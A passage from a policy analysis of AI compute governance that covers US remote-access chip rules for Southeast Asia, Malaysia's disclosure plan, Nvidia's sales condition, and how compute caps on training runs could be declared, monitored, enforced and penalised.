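Xiao was the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, from 2017 to 2021. He arranged subsidies and electricity for a Bitcoin-mining company there. According to Chinese state media, the company used about a tenth of the city's electricity. Xiao had officials produce false reports and record the company's power use under a different category. In August 2023, a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for abusing his power and taking bribes, which covered many dealings besides mining.

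Most of this took place before the 2021 ban, when Beijing was only asking local governments to guide miners out of the business, so the case does not show that an official defied the ban itself. It does show how local protection can corrupt evidence that looks independent. An inspector in Beijing who checked Fuzhou's electricity statistics would have found the miners' power use under the wrong heading. China's pollution readings became more accurate when officials lost control of the monitors, and the same would be true of electricity data. An authority that uses electricity data to find hidden computing needs readings directly from the meter or the grid company, before a local office has classified them.

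### Why AI training is harder to scatter and easier to disguise

Cryptocurrency mining can survive a ban in small, scattered sites because machines earn coins in proportion to their share of the world's mining, whether or not there are others nearby. A warehouse with thirty mining machines might draw 100 kilowatts. The same power would run about 70 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, and they would take more than 11 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A thousand such warehouses could hold enough chips for a large training run, but somebody would have to link them and accept the losses found in Rahman's simulations of distributed training. A ban that left a fifth of a country's AI chips in small, unconnected sites would therefore still prevent most frontier training.

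However, one large protected site could defeat it. The 32 racks in Jakarta occupy part of one building. A multibillion-dollar data centre also gives a local leader far more to protect than a mine does, because it brings construction work, tax revenue and prestige.

AI training is also harder to recognise than Bitcoin mining. A Bitcoin machine has practically no other use, so an inspector who finds a hall full of them knows it is a mine. A hall full of H100s could be used to train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. Local officials can therefore protect an operator without hiding the building, simply by accepting the operator's description of the work.

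Hardware supply makes AI computing easier to oversee than Bitcoin mining. Chinese companies make most Bitcoin mining machines, so foreign governments could not have helped to enforce the ban by withholding them. The most capable AI chips come from a few companies that follow American export rules, so the United States can stop future deliveries to a data centre that its officials cannot enter.

### Licences for whole countries

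The November 2026 rule applies this power to countries as well as companies. It requires a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Holland & Knight add that chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved companies.

Country licences work best where the host government has no law or no inspectors. Before the seller ships anything, the Bureau can ask who is buying the chips, who will use them and where they will go, without relying on a local official to notice the sale. But once it has granted a licence, it needs somebody in the country to check whether the buyer told the truth.

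A buyer who wants to divert chips can also move to a sixth country. The National Law Review notes that the rule lets the Bureau add countries, but the Bureau would normally do so only after seeing signs of diversion, when many of the chips may already have been diverted. Requiring licences for every country would close that gap but create far more paperwork, and the Bureau has only just withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to do this.

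Most of the burden falls on lawful businesses. An honest Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence, while a competitor with an American parent can receive the same chips without one if the supplier files monthly reports. US authorities can punish American-owned companies more easily, which is a reasonable ground for the exemption. But ownership doesn't show who rents the chips, and the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage abroad. Malaysia and its neighbours may well suspect that this advantage was part of the purpose.

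The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by the bank CIMB that the restrictions could, in the worst case, lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes six months of disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of current construction. The loss would be modest for the whole economy, but the industry has more political weight than this suggests, because data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), more than a third, of the RM350.4 billion in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

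### Threats against governments that look away

The Bureau has announced penalties for governments that gain from evasion. Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Whether the threat works depends on how likely the host government thinks the penalty is. Suppose tolerating forbidden tenants is worth $300 million a year to a country, and US measures would cost it $2 billion a year. The threat deters the government only if the government thinks the chance of those measures is above 15%. It may think the chance is lower, because the measures would also hurt American companies. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says that Western companies dominate the country's largest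 data centres. Washington also took well over a year to blacklist Megaspeed, a single company it was already investigating.

A threat can also make a government less willing to report what it finds. If Malaysia discovers that 3,000 chips are missing and tells the United States, the response may be help or new restrictions. The United States could reduce this risk by promising not to penalise a country for breaches that it reports and prosecutes itself.

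### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia has responded mostly by promising to cooperate. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). After the US rule came out, he said operators should comply with it. But CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that he also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, and added, "We cannot simply accuse." The government has since promised to tell operators not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. The US listing places three of them in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government says only two are Malaysian.

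Under the plan, data centres would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. Comparing the two could reveal missing chips. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 megawatts when all of them are busy. If it never draws more than 9 megawatts, about 3,600 of the chips are idle or gone, which gives an inspector a reason to count the chips on site.

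This comparison would not reveal a forbidden tenant, because a chip uses the same power whoever rents it. The government needs customer records to find one. The trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari says the ministry will collect customer information under the new requirements. An analyst at MBSB Research told the newspaper that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators rent out only space and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. The law would have to put the reporting duty on both the seller of the computing power and the owner of the building.

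The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, but the US deadline for existing services is in February. Malaysia can already act against illegal re-exports under a 2010 law that controls some trade in strategic goods. It has fewer legal powers against an operator that rents chips to a Chinese company without moving them.

It is hard to tell from this record whether Malaysia lacks information or is reluctant to act on it. Washington could find out by giving Malaysia the importers' names it has requested, along with serial numbers and an offer to pay for inspections. If Malaysia lacked only information, it would then send inspectors. If it kept asking for clarification, reluctance would be the better explanation.

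### Nvidia's 50% condition

A chipmaker can refuse to supply a data centre whatever the host government does. According to Mint's summary of a CNBC report based on unnamed sources, Nvidia has told customers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the US government acted, so a chipmaker can act faster than a government.

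The condition resembles the Bureau's majority-use test, but it measures a share, and a share says little about the amount of compute:

| Cloud company | Chips rented to Chinese firms | Nvidia's reported condition | November 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (9.5 million TPP) | Exceeded | Not exceeded |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,900 (78 million TPP) | Not exceeded | Exceeded more than six times over |

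A company can also lower its Chinese tenants' share by buying more chips for other customers. If Nvidia counts all of a buyer's chips together, the buyer could even devote an entire data centre to a Chinese firm. The condition is therefore useful mainly against businesses that exist to serve Chinese customers. Nvidia must also rely on what buyers tell it, and it loses revenue each time it enforces the condition.

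### Whose rule is it?

China's government objects to the whole approach. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A data-centre operator with business in both countries could face penalties from each.

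The objection is weak for future sales, since a country may attach conditions to what it exports. China did so itself in October 2025, when it announced controls on foreign products containing its rare earths, though it suspended them the next month. The objection is much stronger for chips that a foreign company already owns. If a Malaysian company bought its chips lawfully and rents them out in Malaysia, most people would expect Malaysian law to govern who may use them.

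American policy also makes the rule harder to defend abroad. The US government now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. This creates "ambiguity and enforcement challenges", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. A host government may reasonably ask why it should turn away a Chinese tenant who might get a licence to buy similar chips at home. It would have more reason to enforce a limit that it had helped write and that applied to American developers too.

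Pressure on hosts may also push Chinese developers towards chips that the United States does not control. Some already combine older Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, Triolo told Pak. The economist Haishi Li expects the restrictions to slow Chinese AI companies by raising their costs, but also to leave the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers. Those chipmakers cannot yet meet demand, and Triolo says developers still prefer Nvidia. He thinks supply could begin to catch up in 2027.

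China has wanted its own chip industry for years, so the November rule at most adds to its reasons for building one. Washington can still influence host governments by withholding American chips, but that influence will shrink as alternatives improve. Malaysia's disclosure plan has the same weakness. It covers only chips subject to US export controls, so a data centre could run entirely on Chinese-made chips without having to declare any of them.

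## How a cap is applied and what happens after a breach

A government willing to enforce a cap on training compute also has to act in time. Although a late report is still useful, a suspension is useless once there is nothing left to prevent.

Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a developer trains on 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The training run uses about 10^24 FLOP a day and passes the cap on day 97. A provider that adds up usage every 30 days would record 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP on day 90 and 1.24 × 10^26 on day 120. Those records would be accurate enough for a report, but the provider would discover the breach more than three weeks after it happened.

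### From declaration to appeal

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold compute until the developer proves it has approval, and pause a run that exceeds the approved amount. They say the US government would still need legal authority to make providers halt a run, rules on who may use compute at a given scale, and an official channel between regulators and providers.

The procedure would start with an **advance declaration**, in which the developer would tell the authority how much compute it planned to use, on which chips, at which sites and through which accounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most demanding version, which would require the declaration to include all the training code and data. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,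 a research group that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

Authorisation would then set a compute total for the run. The provider should confirm the approval directly with the authority, because a customer could forge a letter. The approval also has to specify how to count compute. If the provider had only billing records and assumed peak speed, the run above would appear to hit the cap on day 39. The counting rule must also cover discarded work, since the developer may throw out a week's work after a fault and repeat it.

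The provider would keep a running total, updated at least daily, and send a warning at 80% of the approved amount. In the example, the warning would come on day 78 and leave the developer about 19 days to finish or apply for more compute.

The provider would suspend a training run when it reached the limit. It would first let the developer save a copy of the partly trained model, so that a mistaken suspension would delay the work but not destroy it. At $2 per chip-hour, 30,000 idle chips cost about $1.4 million a day. Heim and colleagues also mention milder steps, such as reducing the customer's chips. Halving the number of chips near the limit would double the time left for an inquiry.

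The provider has to preserve evidence at the same moment, before anyone can alter or delete it. It would freeze its usage logs, account records and messages with the customer, and give the authority a digital fingerprint of each file so that later changes can be detected. The saved model is also evidence, but it is nearly the model that the cap forbids, so the developer should not be able to move it to another provider during the inquiry.

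The last step is an **appeal**, which Heim and colleagues call for but don't describe. The developer might argue that the provider had miscounted or had combined two unrelated jobs. If an appeal automatically restarted a run that was 95% complete, the developer could finish it within five days. The job should therefore stay suspended during the appeal, so the developer needs a quick decision, and compensation if the authority was wrong. The draft treaty's article on training gives the developer no appeal.

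### What each kind of cap misses

A cap can limit a single training run, the capacity available to one customer, or the total capacity of a provider or country.

A limit on a single training run targets powerful models most directly, but developers can also improve a model without a large new run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways to do this: training a smaller existing model further, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute each time the model answers. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts at each answer. The example shows why a limit on pretraining, the main run that creates a model, isn't enough.

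A cap can count post-training, which is further training after pretraining. Serving the model to users is harder to include, because a popular chatbot can use enormous amounts of compute without becoming more capable.

A limit on a customer's capacity, like the one in the November 2026 remote-access rule, counts chips regardless of what they are used for, so it covers pretraining, post-training and serving.

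The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule set limits on chip totals. Most countries outside a group of close US allies would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Providers with a worldwide authorisation would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Neither limit would have stopped one customer from using all the permitted chips for a single run.

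| What the cap limits | What the provider must know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | Which jobs belong to the run, and their total FLOP | Split runs, compute for serving, and post-training unless the law counts it |
| One customer's capacity | Who controls the customer and how many chips it can use | Slow training, and chips from other providers |
| A provider's or country's total | How many chips there are and where | How much any one customer uses, and for what |

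### The draft treaty's limits

Scher and colleagues combine a limit on runs with a limit on capacity. Their proposed treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 38 times that amount. The treaty would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to stop developers from substantially improving existing models. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. A technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities during training.

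Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The remote-access rule's limit is about 47 times higher. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

The capacity limit also narrows a gap in the rule on runs. The definitions do not say whether several rounds of training on one model count as a single run, so a developer might train in repeated rounds just below 10^22 FLOP without ever asking for approval. But on 16 unmonitored H100s, the developer would need about two years to reach a total of 10^24 FLOP.

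If the technical body could not confirm what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which an authority has to find signs of a breach before it can stop a customer.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight international proposals. Four include approval before training, and four include a way to disable chips remotely, but only two include know-your-customer checks by compute providers. The proposed treaties mostly rely on inspectors and hardware, perhaps because a rival government would not accept a provider's word.

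The draft treaty is weakest when one of its two leading members is the suspect. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires consensus in the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on pressure such as sanctions, much as it would without a treaty.

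No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to do so does not exist. The EU, California, New York and Illinois attach duties to large models but do not set a maximum size for a training run. Ansari compares the EU Act with the revoked US order and the UK's emerging voluntary code, and finds that all three use training compute only to trigger obligations. None of the main Western laws caps training compute itself, though a country not covered here may have a hard limit.

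### Most flags are false alarms

A provider can safely suspend a declared run when it reaches its approved total, because the provider can measure how much compute the run has used. Suspending an undeclared job because software has flagged it as possible training is much riskier.

Suppose providers run 10,000 large jobs in a year, and ten of them are concealed training runs. A test catches 95% of the concealed runs and wrongly flags 2% of the other jobs:

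- true flags: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- false flags: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

Only about one flag in 22 correctly identifies a concealed run. The test is rarely wrong about any individual job, but there are about a thousand lawful jobs for every concealed run, so even rare errors produce far more false flags than true ones.

Real tests may do worse. Heim and colleagues cite software that was 95% accurate at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs. But most of the test data came from jobs that researchers ran themselves on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of lawful jobs, only one flag in 54 would be correct.

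If the 200 lawful jobs used 1,000 chips each, suspending them all for a week would waste about $67 million of compute at $2 per chip-hour. Some customers would also lose services they depended on. Providers would soon have a strong reason to make the test less sensitive.

A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a job is a concealed run from one in 1,000 to one in 22, which is enough to justify a closer look. Suppose a second check catches 90% of the remaining concealed runs and clears 95% of the lawful jobs. That leaves about nine concealed runs and ten lawful jobs, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The second check has to use different evidence, such as the customer's business records, because a chatbot whose network traffic looks like training will look the same if its traffic is checked again.

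| Evidence | Step it justifies |
|---|---|
| One automated flag | Preserve the logs, ask the customer to explain, and monitor the job more closely |
| A flag and a second, independent sign, or a refusal to answer | Inspect, and stop the customer from adding chips |
| A flagged job likely to pass the cap before an inspection can finish | A short pause with a fixed end date |
| A declared run at its approved total | Automatic suspension |
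| A confirmed hidden run above the cap | Termination, seizure of the saved model, and penalties |

A flag alone therefore justifies only steps that the authority can easily reverse. It should not lead to a public accusation, a fine or an open-ended suspension.

### Penalties for a provider too important to close

If a developer that breaks a cap can pay a fine and keep the model, the fine is just part of the cost of training it. The authority should therefore also be able to seize the trained weights and ban their use, although it can never be sure that it has found every copy.

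A company's shareholders bear the cost of a **fine**. Even the $500 million penalty in the earlier examples would be only about half a day's revenue for Microsoft. The threat of a fine is credible because such a company would survive it, but the fine would have to be far larger to affect its decisions. A share of worldwide revenue would work better than a fixed sum.

Heim and colleagues suggest licensing cloud providers as governments license operators of critical infrastructure. The **loss of an operating licence** would affect everyone who uses the provider. Hospitals, banks and government departments depend on the largest clouds, and some governments store classified data there. Amazon's managers know that no minister would shut down its cloud business because of one hidden training run.

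A narrower licence would make the threat of withdrawal more believable. The authority could license individual sites to host large training runs and withdraw that permission without interrupting ordinary services, such as hosting hospital records. The provider would lose some of its most valuable customers. Customers with lawful training runs would still need time to move.

The **loss of chip supply** mainly affects the provider's future growth. Existing services can continue, so this penalty is more credible than closure. It becomes more serious with time, because AI chips usually last only a few years. The Commerce Department's export-control office warned in May 2025 that foreign companies could be added to its Entity List for training certain models for Chinese firms, according to Mondaq. Export controls don't cover domestic sales, so cutting off chips to an American provider's domestic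 sites would need another law. Google designs its own chips, so the authority would have to restrict the factories that make them.

**Personal liability** applies to the managers who ordered or hid the breach. The threat remains credible as the company grows, because prosecuting a manager does not shut down a data centre. A company can reimburse a manager's fine unless the law forbids it, but the manager must serve any prison sentence personally.

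It is hard to prove who in a company knew about a breach. The law could require a named senior manager to sign each declaration and each monthly total, giving prosecutors a specific statement to test. Without such a rule, the company might blame a junior engineer. Prosecutors may also be unable to reach a manager abroad if the host government refuses to cooperate.

When a provider is too important to close, the most credible combination of penalties is probably a fine based on revenue, a ban on hosting large training runs at the site concerned, and prosecution of the managers responsible. A repeated breach could lead to a temporary halt to chip deliveries. Even these penalties need an authority willing to confront a company that its own government depends on.

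### Objections to caps and shut-off powers

Caps could threaten **privacy**, because whoever enforces them learns what companies are computing. Heim and colleagues reply that a running total needs only usage data that providers largely hold already, and that the scheme would cover a few large companies rather than individuals. That answers the objection well for a simple cap, but not for the draft treaty, which would show all of a developer's code and data to an international body. Scher and colleagues would supervise and log that access and stop inspectors from taking data away, but inspectors could still remember and reuse ideas they had seen.

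A cap might also increase market concentration. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, and a provider such as Google could gain from pausing a competing customer's run. The best response is to set the threshold high enough to exempt small companies and have a public authority decide on every suspension, including those of a provider's own runs. A threshold as low as 16 H100s would not exempt small companies, since many could afford that many chips.

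The objection about algorithmic progress is harder to answer. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train will take about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could then train it in 27 days instead of two years.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly review the limit and lower it when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body immediately change the limits for 30 days in an emergency, after which the United States and China must both agree.

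Lower limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and 1,000 can do so in a month. *The Closing Window*, a paper from August 2026, suggests that if developers spread training over small clusters, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower their permitted size, or ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic. Each option either intrudes further on ordinary users or leaves skilled evaders a way around the rules.

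Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Research would also be much harder to police than chips, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. Without such a ban, a cap on compute provides a delay, whose length depends on how fast the algorithms improve.

The last objection is that a government could **abuse shut-off powers**, using them against a political opponent's company or to help a national champion. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is the greater danger, because whoever builds superintelligence first could gain unmatched power. That reply will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence soon.

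Providers can already cut customers off under their own terms of service, and a law could make that power more accountable. It could limit the power to specified training jobs, require written reasons, and end each suspension after a few days unless a court extends it. Requiring two independent bodies to agree would also make abuse harder. But the draft treaty requires approval by both American and Chinese inspectors, which gives each country a veto over the other's medium-sized training runs and gives the rest of the world no vote.
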